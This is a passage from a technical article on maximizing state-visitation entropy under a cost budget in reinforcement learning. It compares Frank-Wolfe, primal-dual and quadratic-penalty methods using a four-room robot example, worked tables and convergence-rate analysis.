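| 4 | (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) | (0.450, 0.250, 0.250, 0.050) | 0.050 | 1.202 |
| 5 | (0, 0.9, 0, 0.1) | (0.360, 0.380, 0.200, 0.060) | 0.060 | 1.226 |
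| 6 | (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.300, 0.317, 0.317, 0.067) | 0.067 | 1.270 |
| 30 | (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1) | (0.300, 0.303, 0.303, 0.093) | 0.093 | 1.306 |

In rounds 2 and 3, an unvisited safe room has a higher reward than room 4, so the solver leaves the budget unused. From round 4 on, room 4 has the highest reward, so the solver visits it as much as the budget allows and spends the rest of the time in the least visited safe room. The entropy dips slightly in round 4 because equal weighting fixes the step length in advance. It then rises towards the optimum of 1.314, and the remaining gap is roughly 0.22 divided by the number of rounds.

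An operator can use the Frank-Wolfe gap to decide when to stop without knowing the optimum. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) describes this standard measure, which is the planner's score on the current pseudo-reward minus the mixture's score. Because entropy is concave, the gap is never smaller than the true shortfall. After round 3, with unsmoothed entropy, the gap is 0.217 and the shortfall is 0.107.

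The solver makes this approach difficult. For a robot with a neural network policy, each round requires a full constrained training run, and many methods for such runs themselves adjust a multiplier.

### Putting a price into the pseudo-reward

The alternative is to leave the planner unconstrained and subtract $\mu c(s,a)$ from the pseudo-reward. For a fixed $\mu$, this is the Frank-Wolfe method applied to the Lagrangian. With the correct multiplier for the four rooms, $\mu=\ln 3$, the planner first picks each safe room once and then room 4. After four rounds the mixture has a cost of 0.25, which is 2.5 times the budget. The planner then picks each safe room twice more, and after ten rounds the mixture equals the optimal $(0.3,0.3,0.3,0.1)$.

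One of the ten policies, however, always keeps the robot by the stairwell. Only the average over many episodes is within budget. Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in a study of warehouse control, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*. Their example is a mixture that alternates between danger zones to the left and right of a safe region. Each policy breaks the constraint, but the violations cancel out in the average. They also prove that a nearly optimal mixture contains a single policy whose Lagrangian value is close to the optimum, and in their simulations a single policy satisfied all the constraints. The proof is for linear rewards and does not help with entropy. In the four rooms, each policy on the list has zero entropy, so none of them is useful for exploration on its own.

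The two approaches also give different guarantees when the planner is inexact. If a CMDP solver may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon_c$, the mixture also exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon_c$, regardless of the number of rounds. Giving the solver a budget of $b-\varepsilon_c$ removes this excess. In the four rooms, lowering the budget from 0.10 to 0.09 reduces entropy by only 0.012 nats.

When a penalty with multiplier $\mu$ replaces the cost constraint, the proof bounds only the error in the Lagrangian, which combines entropy and cost. That error can come from exceeding the budget or from uneven coverage, and the bound does not separate the two. In the four rooms, a Lagrangian error of 0.01 nats is compatible with a cost of 0.145, which is 45% over the budget of 0.1. The multiplier must also be right, because at $\mu=1$ even a perfect planner would exceed the budget by giving room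 4 a share of 0.109.

The constrained planner is the better choice when each policy must be safe to run by itself and a reliable solver exists. A Lagrangian penalty on cost is simpler to implement, since any standard learning algorithm can serve as the planner. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) uses Frank-Wolfe differently, to solve the inner problem of a method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian.

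### The loop as a game

Zahavy and colleagues show that Frank-Wolfe is equivalent to a game between two algorithms, one that sets rewards and one that chooses policies. For entropy, the game comes from the identity

$$H(d) = \min_r\Big\{\langle r,d\rangle + \ln\sum_s e^{-r(s)}\Big\}.$$

The minimum is at $r(s)=-\ln d(s)$. The reward player minimizes the expression, so it lowers the reward wherever the robot spends a lot of time. The logarithm stops it from lowering all rewards at once. The policy player maximizes the expression by collecting as much reward as possible.

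Under follow-the-leader, the reward player always chooses the reward that would have been best against the average of all past policies. That reward is the gradient of the entropy at the average. If the policy player responds with an optimal policy for that reward, the two players together carry out the Frank-Wolfe loop with equal weights.

The game view gives a more flexible guarantee. A player's regret is the difference between its average result and that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Zahavy and colleagues prove that the shortfall of the averaged policies is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, so the policy player does not have to solve each problem completely, as long as its regret becomes small over time. They demonstrate this with UCRL2, which estimates the transition probabilities and plans with the most favourable ones consistent with the data. It needs a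 number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^3$ for solving each round's problem almost completely. This comparison assumes that the reward player is given the true occupancy measure. If it has to estimate the measure from fresh samples each round, the total returns to $1/\varepsilon^3$.

With a cost limit, the reward player must also choose the multiplier $\mu$. Follow-the-leader then fails because the best multiplier in hindsight is infinite when the past average is over budget and zero when it is under budget. Zahavy and colleagues recommend changing the multiplier in small steps instead.

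### One long run instead of many episodes

A mixture of policies requires the robot to return to its charging station before each new policy is drawn. *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes* (Cheung, 2019) studies an agent that has only one uninterrupted run. Each step produces a vector of outcomes, and the objective is a concave function of the average vector. For entropy, the vector has a 1 for the current state and 0 for every other state, so the average gives the fraction of steps spent in each state so far.

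In a single run, switching policies takes time. Cheung's main example can be pictured as a building where several rooms open only onto a central hall, and only time in the rooms counts. A robot that changes rooms too often wastes time in the hall, while one that changes too seldom goes for long periods with its time divided unevenly among the rooms. Cheung proves that in some such environments every stationary policy has a shortfall that does not vanish, however long the run.

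Simply combining Frank-Wolfe with UCRL2 fails as well, because the slope changes after every step and can trigger far too many policy switches. Cheung limits the switches with a threshold. At every step, the agent measures the distance between the current slope and the slope it used to compute its current policy, and adds this distance to a running total. It computes a new policy only when the total exceeds a limit $Q$, or when it has doubled its number of visits to some state-action pair. A larger $Q$ means fewer switches but a less even record.

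For entropy, the shortfall after $T$ steps is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$D\Big(\frac{|S|}{T}\Big)^{1/3} + D\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma\,|S|\,|A|}{T}}.$$

Here $D$ is the expected travel time between the two states hardest to connect, $|A|$ is the average number of actions per state, and $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states a single action can lead to. In a long run, the first term dominates, so halving the shortfall takes eight times as many steps.

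Cheung also analyses budgets, but with an ordinary reward instead of entropy. The agent starts with $bT$ units of each resource and must stop when any of them runs out. This limits actual consumption in a single run, which is stricter than limiting expected cost. Such a limit would suit the battery of an electric vehicle.

### Too many states to count

The bounds so far grow with the number of states, which rules out large problems. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid this by assuming that known features describe the environment. In their basic setting, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ is

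$$P(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}M\,\psi(s').$$

The agent knows the feature vectors $\phi$ and $\psi$ and has to learn only the matrix $M$, whose size does not depend on the number of states.

Their algorithm also computes a pseudo-reward from an estimated occupancy measure, but it is not a Frank-Wolfe method. In each round it improves the current policy by a single step rather than solving for a new one, and it adds a bonus for actions whose consequences are still uncertain. When it collects fresh runs in every round, the number of runs it needs is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. A second version reuses old runs and reduces this to $1/\varepsilon^2$, apart from an error from restricting the policy to a manageable class. To reuse runs collected by other policies, it works backwards from each time step to predict which features the current policy would encounter. The same rate holds in a more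 general setting where the agent does not know $\psi$.

For entropy, these rates depend on a fixed smoothing parameter $\tau$. The bound for the second version includes a term proportional to $1/(\tau\varepsilon)^2$. In a very large environment, most states' shares of visits are far below any moderate $\tau$, so the smoothed objective no longer resembles entropy. Reducing $\tau$ by a factor of ten can multiply the number of runs by 100, so the number of runs can still depend indirectly on the number of states. Lin and colleagues include safety limits only as a penalty in the objective, so their method does not guarantee that the result stays within a budget. It also outputs an equally weighted mixture of all the policies produced in training.

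### Storing the mixture or training a single network

In their largest experiment, Hazan and colleagues use policy networks with about 100,000 weights, so storing a thousand of them would take only around 0.4 gigabytes. A bigger drawback is that later training on a real task usually starts from a single network.

Wolf and colleagues object that averaging or sampling policies in parameter space is generally ill-defined for neural networks. They are right about averaging, because a network built from the average of two networks' weights can behave like neither. But storing the networks and drawing one per episode is well defined, though inconvenient.

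To obtain a single policy, one can record the states and actions of the mixture and train a new network to imitate them. With enough data and a flexible enough network, this recovers the policy $d(s,a)/d(s)$, which has the same discounted occupancy measure as the mixture but can behave very differently over longer periods. For example, when the three policies from the first three rounds of the table are combined this way, with the robot starting in room 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the new policy has a probability of about 1.1% per step of leaving room 1 for room 2, and the same probability of leaving for room 3. It never comes back from either, so a robot that runs it for thousands of steps almost certainly ends up stuck in a safe room.

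Imitation errors can also push the cost over budget. If the new network takes a wrong action once in 1,000 steps, and the run stops at random after 99 steps on average, the robot has up to a 10% chance of leaving its intended path before the run ends. In the worst case, this raises the cost from 0.1 to about 0.2. The new network therefore needs its own safety test, even if every policy in the mixture was within budget.

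### Tests in continuous control

Hazan and colleagues tested their method without a cost limit on three simulated control tasks. For MountainCar (a car in a valley) and Pendulum, they divided the two-dimensional state space into grids of 90 and 64 cells, respectively. In both, the entropy rose with training, and the mixture covered more of the grid than random actions did.

The third task was Ant, a four-legged robot with 29 state variables. They reduced these to seven, the robot's position and five random combinations of the other variables, and divided the result into a grid. As they added policies to the mixture, the robot reached more distinct positions in the same amount of time. However, the grid has about 194 million cells and each estimate used only 100,000 steps, so nearly all cells were empty. The experiment shows that the loop can spread a robot over a plane, but it gives little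 evidence of how evenly the robot covers the full state space. They call these tests preliminary.

A literature search found no Frank-Wolfe method for maximizing state entropy under a cost limit that has been tested in continuous control, and Wolf and colleagues mention none in their survey of related work. The closest methods solve different problems. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) uses Frank-Wolfe to design safe data collection for comparing policies, while keeping the expected reward above a fixed fraction of an existing policy's. *Escaping from Zero Gradient* uses Frank-Wolfe to enforce limits on individual actions, such as a maximum torque. These limits do not restrict the cost a robot accumulates over time.

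## Primal-dual methods

An unconstrained planner finds the best policy within budget if the pseudo-reward penalizes cost with the right multiplier, which is $\mu=\ln 3$ in the four rooms. In a real environment, the right multiplier is unknown before training. Primal-dual methods learn it together with the policy, raising it while the policy is over budget and lowering it while part of the budget is unused. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.

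### Adjusting the price

Training alternates between two updates. The first moves the policy uphill on the Lagrangian, $H(d)-\mu(\langle c,d\rangle-b)$, with $\mu$ held fixed. The second measures the expected cost of the current policy, whose occupancy measure is $d_k$, and changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess:

$$\mu_{k+1} = \max\{0,\ \mu_k+\eta\,(\langle c,d_k\rangle-b)\}.$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The maximum keeps the multiplier nonnegative, since a negative multiplier would reward the robot for standing by the stairwell.

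In the four rooms the policy update can be exact, because the best share for room 4 at price $\mu$ is $e^{-\mu}/(3+e^{-\mu})$. Start at $\mu=0$ with $\eta=2$. The robot spends a quarter of its time in room 4, which is 0.15 over the budget of 0.10, so the multiplier rises by $2\times0.15=0.30$. At this price the share falls to 0.198, and so on:

| Updates so far | Multiplier $\mu$ | Share of room 4 | Excess over budget |
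|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.198 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.069 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.129 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.109 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 1.09 | 0.101 | 0.001 |

Every policy in the table is over budget because the multiplier approaches $\ln3\approx1.10$ from below. If $\mu$ started at 3 instead, the share would rise from 0.016 towards the budget of 0.10 without exceeding it.

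The multiplier update is gradient descent on $D(\mu)$, the highest value of the Lagrangian at multiplier $\mu$, because the slope of $D$ is the budget minus the cost of the policy that attains that value. Textbooks call the update dual ascent because they usually state the main problem as a minimization. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same formula for the slope in ordinary CMDPs. In the four rooms, $D(\mu)=\ln(3+e^{-\mu})+0.1\mu$, which is never below the constrained optimum of 1.314 nats and equals it at $\mu=\ln 3$.

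Close to the optimum, each update with $\eta=2$ removes about 18% of the remaining error. Larger steps converge faster up to about $\eta=11$. Above that, the multiplier overshoots, and above about 22 it never converges. With $\eta=25$, the run ends up alternating between shares of 0.157 and 0.043.

When the policy is a neural network, finding the best policy for each new Lagrange multiplier would take a full training run. Practical algorithms instead take a single gradient step on the policy per multiplier update, which requires the gradient of the entropy with respect to the network's parameters.

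### The gradient of a nonlinear objective

Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy, $d_\theta$ its occupancy measure, and $J$ the matrix of derivatives of every share in $d_\theta$ with respect to every parameter. With an ordinary reward $r$, the objective is $\langle r,d_\theta\rangle$ and its gradient is $J^\top r$. Nobody could compute $J$ for a large problem, but the policy gradient theorem gives the product $J^\top r$ as an average over runs:

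$$J^{\top}r=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}G_k\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_k|s_k)\Big],\qquad G_k=\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $G_k$ is the discounted reward from step $k$ onwards, and the gradient next to it is the direction in parameter space that makes the action taken at step $k$ more likely. A high reward after an action pushes the policy towards that action.

Now replace the linear objective with any smooth function $F(d_\theta)$. By the chain rule,

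$$\nabla_\theta F(d_\theta)=J^{\top}\,\nabla_d F(d_\theta).$$

The gradient of $F$ with respect to the policy parameters has the same form as the gradient of expected reward, with the slope of $F$ in place of $r$. For the Lagrangian, that slope is the pseudo-reward $-\ln d(s)-\mu c(s,a)$, up to a constant. Ying and colleagues call it the shadow reward. An algorithm can therefore run the current policy, estimate $d$ from the visits, compute the pseudo-reward, and take one ordinary policy gradient step with the pseudo-reward held fixed. It then updates $\mu$ and repeats the process.

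For example, suppose the robot still divides its time evenly when the price reaches 0.30. The pseudo-reward is then $1.39-0.30=1.09$ in room 4 and 1.39 elsewhere, so the gradient step moves time out of room 4. At this price, the gradient stops shifting time between rooms once room 4's share falls to 0.198, because all four rooms then have a pseudo-reward of 1.32.

Sampling noise in the estimated visitation shares makes the pseudo-reward wrong on average, a difficulty that ordinary rewards do not have. If the true share of a room is 0.10, and an estimate from one run is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, the estimate is right on average. But the average of $-\ln\hat d$ is 2.45, while the correct value is 2.30.

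### The game with constraints

The game of Zahavy and colleagues, in which one player sets rewards and the other chooses policies, also extends to constraints. Zahavy and colleagues allow any limit of the form $g(d)\le0$ with $g$ convex. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes, so

$$g(d)=\max_v\{\langle v,d\rangle-g^*(v)\},$$

where $v$ is the slope of a plane and the Fenchel conjugate $g^*(v)$ sets its height. In the Lagrangian, the multiplier $\mu$ multiplies this expression. The reward player has to choose both $\mu$ and $v$, and their product spoils the convexity of its problem. Substituting $\zeta=\mu v$ restores it:

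$$-\mu\,g(d)=\min_\zeta\{\mu\,g^*(\zeta/\mu)-\langle\zeta,d\rangle\}.$$

The expression in braces is jointly convex in $\mu$ and $\zeta$, and linear in $d$. The policy player receives only a reward with $\zeta$ subtracted, so any algorithm that can play the unconstrained game can also play this one.

With a budget on expected cost, $g$ is linear with constant gradient $c$, so $\zeta=\mu c$ and the construction reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian penalty. The extension matters for nonlinear constraints, such as a cap on how far the robot's visits may differ from a human demonstrator's.

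One player can choose the multiplier $\mu$ and all the slopes jointly, in small steps, or a third player can adjust $\mu$ while the second still sets rewards from the gradient of the entropy. The three-player version is closest to the algorithms described above, which recompute the pseudo-reward and adjust $\mu$ separately. Zahavy and colleagues do not analyse its regret or separately bound how far the result can exceed the limit.

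### How hidden convexity leads to the optimum

Ying and colleagues do prove such bounds for an algorithm that takes one gradient step on the parameters and one on the multiplier per iteration. Their proof uses hidden convexity to show that the gradient steps do not stall at a poor solution.

Let $d_t$ be the current occupancy measure and $d^*$ the constrained optimum. Consider a blend of the two, $(1-\varepsilon)d_t+\varepsilon d^*$, with a small $\varepsilon$. Because the Lagrangian is concave in $d$, moving to the blend would shrink the gap to $d^*$ by at least a factor of $1-\varepsilon$. If small changes in $d$ correspond to small changes in $\theta$, some parameters near the current ones produce the blend. A gradient step of suitable length does almost as well as moving to them, with an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The multiplier also changes a little, by an amount proportional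 to its step size $\eta$. Writing $\Delta_t$ for the gap in the Lagrangian, the result is

$$\Delta_{t+1}\le(1-\varepsilon)\Delta_t+C_1\varepsilon^2+C_2\eta,$$

with constants $C_1$ and $C_2$. Over $T$ iterations, the average gap is then at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon T}+\varepsilon+\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}.$$

The algorithm never computes the blend, so $\varepsilon$ exists only in the proof and can take whatever value gives the best bound.

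The Lagrangian mixes entropy and cost, so separating them takes a further step. Ying and colleagues cap the multiplier at 1 plus an upper bound on its optimal value $\mu^*$, which they obtain from Slater's condition. In the four rooms the cap is about 3.88. The extra 1 keeps $\mu^*+1$ within the cap, and comparing the run with that multiplier turns a bound on the Lagrangian into a bound on the violation. The separation adds a term of order $1/(\eta T)$. With $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$ and $\eta=T^{-2/3}$, no term exceeds order $T^{-1/3}$. The average shortfall in the objective and the average violation therefore both shrink at that rate, so halving them takes eight times as many iterations.

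If the objective is strongly concave in $d$, its curvature gives the blend an extra gain that cancels the $\varepsilon^2$ error. The proof can then use a fixed $\varepsilon$, and the rate improves to $T^{-1/2}$, so halving the errors takes only four times as many iterations. State-action entropy meets this condition, but state entropy does not and keeps the slower rate.

### The assumptions behind the proof

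Besides Slater's condition, the proof requires the objective's slope to be bounded and to change at a bounded rate. Plain entropy violates this requirement wherever a state's share $d(s)$ can reach zero, although Ying and colleagues list safe entropy maximization among their examples. The smoothed entropy $H_\sigma$ meets the requirement, as does the shifted entropy $-\sum_s(d(s)+\sigma)\ln(d(s)+\sigma)$, which *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proposes for this purpose.

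The assumption about parameters is harder to satisfy. Near every $\theta$, the map from parameters to occupancy measures must be one-to-one, and the slope of its inverse must stay below one fixed bound. The softmax policy violates this assumption as written, although Ying and colleagues say it is covered. This policy gives every action a score and picks it with probability proportional to the exponential of the score. Adding the same small number to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the map is not one-to-one near any $\theta$. A network with many more parameters than state-action pairs fails for a similar reason. Wolf and colleagues repair the softmax case by fixing the score of one action at zero and keeping the other scores within a bounded range. The proof seems to need only a weaker condition, that every nearby occupancy measure comes from some nearby parameters.

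A more serious problem is that the bound on the inverse rules out states that the robot hardly ever visits. A large change to its behaviour in such a state hardly affects $d$, so a small change in $d$ can require a huge change in $\theta$. Ying and colleagues show that this cannot happen for policies stored as a table of action probabilities if episodes start in every state with positive probability, and Wolf and colleagues make the same assumption about starting states. But the method would be most useful when the robot always starts at its charging station, and the constants can then be enormous, which makes the theoretical guarantees weak.

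### Learning from samples

The rates above assume exact gradients. *Policy-Based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to gradients estimated from runs. Its algorithm collects one run per iteration, and the run's length grows with the logarithm of the number of iterations, $T$. At $\gamma=0.99$ and a million iterations, each run is about 690 steps long.

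Since one run gives a poor estimate of $d$, the algorithm builds on the previous estimate $d_{t-1}$:

$$d_t=\hat d_t+(1-\alpha_t)\big(d_{t-1}-w_t\,\hat d_t\big).$$

Here $\hat d_t$ is the estimate from the new run and $\alpha_t$ is a weight that falls over time. The factor $w_t$ reweights the run as if the previous policy had produced it. The difference between $\hat d_t$ and $w_t\hat d_t$ estimates how much $d$ has changed since the last iteration. Both come from the same run, so much of the noise cancels. The algorithm estimates the policy gradient the same way.

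The factor $w_t$ is a product of probability ratios, one per step of the run, and could become very large if the policy changed quickly. Ying and colleagues therefore give every policy update the same length, whatever the size of the gradient. As a result, strong concavity no longer improves the rate. Both average errors shrink as $T^{-1/4}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, apart from logarithmic factors.

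None of the experiments in the journal version maximizes entropy, so they do not test the pseudo-reward for entropy or its behaviour at small shares. In grid worlds of 8 by 8 and 20 by 20 cells, an agent collects reward for reaching the opposite corner while keeping its occupancy measure close to that of a reference path. The results support the variance reduction, since the method reached higher returns within a fixed number of episodes than it did with $\alpha_t=1$, which discards the old estimates. Averaging 100 runs per iteration instead used 100 times the data of a single run but improved the results only marginally. On the larger grid, the reported averages cover the 12 best of 60 hyperparameter settings, so they show performance after tuning.

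### A tighter budget during training

An operator can remove the remaining violation by training with a budget of $b-\delta$ instead of $b$. If the theory guarantees an average violation of at most $\delta$ for the tighter budget, the average violation of the original budget is zero.

Slater's condition limits what this costs. Suppose a safe policy with occupancy measure $\tilde d$ stays below the budget by $\xi$. Mixing a fraction $\delta/\xi$ of $\tilde d$ into the optimum frees up $\delta$ of the budget, and because entropy is concave, it loses at most

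$$\frac{\delta}{\xi}\,\big(H(d^*)-H(\tilde d)\big).$$

In the four rooms with $\delta=0.02$, this bound is 0.043 nats, and the actual loss is 0.024 nats. Ying and colleagues let $\delta$ shrink at the same rate as the errors, $T^{-1/3}$ in general and $T^{-1/2}$ under strong concavity, so tightening does not slow the convergence of the objective.

The theorem applies only when $\delta$ is smaller than the slack $\xi$. For the four-room building, this takes at least 1.7 million iterations, ignoring the terms that depend on the policy's parameters. However, 20 updates with an exact policy step were enough to come within 0.001 of the budget. In practice, an operator would have to choose $\delta$ by measuring the policy's cost.

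### Working on the occupancy measure directly

Other methods avoid the nonconvexity by storing $d$ itself as a table with one share per state-action pair. Bai and colleagues apply primal-dual updates to this table. They assign multipliers to the flow equations as well as to the cost limit, so the algorithm can run without the transition probabilities. In each iteration, it draws a state-action pair, mostly in proportion to the current shares, and samples a next state from a simulator. It then adjusts the multipliers, multiplies each share by a factor that depends on its estimated slope, and rescales the shares to add up to 1.

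The algorithm averages the tables from all iterations and divides to get a policy. The averaged table satisfies the flow equations only approximately, so it may not belong to any policy. Bai and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for the policy obtained by division. With a tightened constraint, this policy has zero violation in expectation over the randomness of training, and reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

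They call the method model-free because it never estimates transition probabilities, but Wolf and colleagues class it as model-based. It needs a table of all state-action pairs and a simulator that can start from any of them, including those by the stairwell. A physical robot would have to travel to each state first and would incur cost on the way.

One of their tests maximized reward plus state-action entropy in a queue with six states and 16 actions, using 100 simulations of 100,000 iterations. The constraints ended slightly violated without tightening but satisfied with it, and the objective value was similar. The problem is small and entropy is only part of the objective, but the test shows a tightened constraint working with an entropy term.

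Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2021), in *Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Constraint Violations*, estimate the transition probabilities from one long run. Whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair doubles, their algorithm solves a new optimization problem, using favourable transition probabilities and a tightened constraint. The tightening shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Shrinking it faster would leave the constraint violation uncontrolled, while shrinking it more slowly would worsen the objective.

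The shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ and the average violation as $1/T$. Agarwal and colleagues call this zero violation, but they explain that the agent can still exceed the limit early on, as long as the total excess stays below a constant. They also assume that every policy keeps visiting every state. The four-room robot violates this assumption because it can stay in one room forever.

| Method | What it stores | Data for an error of $\varepsilon$ | What the cost guarantee covers |
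|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Policy parameters | About $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples | The average over all policies in training |
| Bai and colleagues | A table of shares | About $1/\varepsilon^2$ simulator calls | One recovered policy, in expectation |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Estimated transition probabilities | About $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps | The total excess over one long run |

The two table-based methods have better rates and more useful guarantees, but they only work for problems small enough to enumerate. A robot with continuous joint angles requires a method that trains a parameterized policy.

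### What an average guarantee allows

Wolf and colleagues object that the guarantee of Ying and colleagues lets policies that are under budget cancel out those that are over. For example, if training produces policies whose share for room 4 alternates between 0.20 and 0, their average equals the budget of 0.10 and the average violation is zero, even though every second policy is at twice the limit. Agarwal and colleagues object to averaging over episodes for the same reason, but they consider an average over time natural when the agent has a single endless run.

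*Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes soft violation, which lets positive and negative deviations cancel, from hard violation, which sums only the positive ones. If 1,000 policies alternate between exceeding the budget by 0.10 and falling 0.10 below it, the soft violation is 0 and the hard violation is $500\times0.10=50$. If the alternation continues, the hard violation grows in proportion to the number of policies.

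The multiplier update makes such cancellation easy. As long as $\mu$ stays strictly between its limits, each update adds $\eta$ times the current excess, so after $T$ updates the average excess is

$$\frac{\mu_T-\mu_0}{\eta\,T}.$$

Any run with a bounded multiplier therefore meets the budget on average in the long term, however much the policies oscillate. The run with $\eta=25$ meets it on average even though every second policy is 57% over budget. Ding, Wei and colleagues, in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, link such oscillation in Lagrangian methods to constraint violations and sensitivity to hyperparameters.

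The objection is weaker for entropy than for a linear reward. With a linear reward, policies that alternate around the optimum can match its value on average. With entropy, alternation has a price. The policies with shares of 0.20 and 0 have an average entropy of 1.239 nats, which is 0.075 below the constrained optimum. Since Ying and colleagues also bound the average shortfall in the objective, a long enough run that satisfies their assumptions cannot keep alternating this widely. More precisely, for every policy,

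$$H(d)\le H(d^*)+\mu^*\big(\langle c,d\rangle-b\big)-\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d^*),$$

where the last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the state distributions, is positive unless they are equal. If the average shortfall and the average violation both go to zero, so does the average divergence from the optimum.

But this happens slowly, because small divergences allow fairly large differences in cost. Policies that alternate between shares of 0.142 and 0.058 have zero average violation and an average entropy only 0.01 nats below the optimum, yet every second policy exceeds the budget by 42%. Tightening the budget would not help much either, since it shifts the average without reducing the swings.

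The usefulness of an average also depends on what is averaged. In the alternating example, the occupancy measures are $(0.267, 0.267, 0.267, 0.2)$ and $(0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0)$. Their average is $(0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1)$, the exact optimum, and division turns it into a single policy that meets the budget by itself. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of average for problems with several rewards. Its algorithm returns one safe policy computed from the average. With high probability, every policy it runs during training also stays within the limits, provided it starts with a strictly safe policy whose costs are known.

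A mixture of the two saved policies also meets the budget, but only on average over episodes. Drawing one policy and keeping it is worse, because there is an even chance that the robot permanently spends twice the permitted time by the stairwell. Ying and colleagues note that an iteration picked at random meets their bounds in expectation, and this single draw likewise meets the budget in expectation.

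Averaging parameters gives no such guarantee, even for a very simple policy. Suppose a softmax policy samples the robot's next room using four scores, with those of the three safe rooms fixed at zero. Room 4 gets a share of 0.20 when its score is $-0.29$ and 0.001 when its score is $-5.81$. The average score, $-3.05$, gives a share of 0.016, whereas the average of the two shares is 0.10. Here the error is safe because it lowers room 4's share, but in a deep network it could raise it instead.

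Engineers who need a single network therefore have to use one that training produced, usually the last. For this reason, *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) argues that convergence of the final policy is the natural goal for theory. Ying and colleagues list it as future work.

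## Penalty methods and the quality of the final policy

Training usually stops when time or money runs out, and the robot then uses the latest policy. If the cost is still oscillating around the budget, the robot's safety depends on when training stopped. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that practitioners routinely take this risk with primal-dual methods.

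An operator could instead save many policies, measure how often each takes a hazardous step, and keep one that is within budget. This works well if the limit is 100 hazardous steps in 1,000, because a few thousand test steps are enough to tell whether a policy meets it. If the limit is 1 in 50,000, a policy at the limit should take only about 20 hazardous steps in a million-step test, and the operator has to repeat the test for every candidate. A training method whose last policy reliably meets the budget would make this search unnecessary.

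### Replacing the multiplier with a penalty

Wolf and colleagues propose such a method, Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP). It has no learned multiplier. Instead, it subtracts the squared excess over the budget from the entropy:

$$\max_\theta\ H(d_\theta)-\beta\,\big[\langle c,d_\theta\rangle-b\big]_+^2.$$

Here $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is now a fixed penalty coefficient. Each iteration has four steps:

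1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, each cut off after a fixed number of steps.
2. Estimate the occupancy measure $\hat d$ from the discounted visit counts, averaged over the batch.
3. Compute one pseudo-reward for the entropy and one for the squared excess.
4. Use the same episodes to estimate the policy gradient for the sum of the two, and take one gradient step. If a parameter leaves its permitted range, move it back to the edge.

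Up to a constant, the combined pseudo-reward for state entropy is

$$r(s,a)=-\ln\hat d(s)-2\beta\,\big[\langle c,\hat d\rangle-b\big]_+\,c(s,a).$$

This is the pseudo-reward of the Lagrangian, with the multiplier $\mu$ replaced by $2\beta$ times the current excess. Suppose the robot in the four rooms spends a quarter of its time in room 4, by the stairwell, with a budget of 0.10 and $\beta=10$. The excess is 0.15, so the multiplier is 3, and room 4 has a pseudo-reward of $1.39-3=-1.61$, compared with 1.39 in the other rooms. The multiplier reaches zero once the share of time in room 4 falls to 0.10.

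A learned multiplier adds up past budget violations, so it can stay high after the policy has returned to the budget. This delay makes primal-dual methods oscillate. The multiplier acts like integral control, while a quadratic penalty acts like proportional control, which reacts without delay but needs a lasting error to produce a lasting correction.

### The violation that remains

At the best solution of the penalized problem, the price equals the slope of the entropy. In the four rooms, the share $x$ of room 4 therefore satisfies

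$$\ln\frac{1-x}{3x}=2\beta\,(x-0.1).$$

The left side is positive at $x=0.1$, so the solution always lies above the budget. For large $\beta$, the excess is about $\mu/(2\beta)$, with $\mu=\ln3$ as before. For small $\beta$, it is less than $\mu/(2\beta)$, because the entropy's slope falls as the share of room 4 rises.

| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Share of room 4 | Excess over budget | Price $2\beta\times$ excess | Entropy (nats) |
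|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.211 | 0.111 | 0.22 | 1.382 |
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.037 | 0.74 | 1.348 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 1.04 | 1.319 |
| 1,000 | 0.1005 | 0.0005 | 1.09 | 1.314 |

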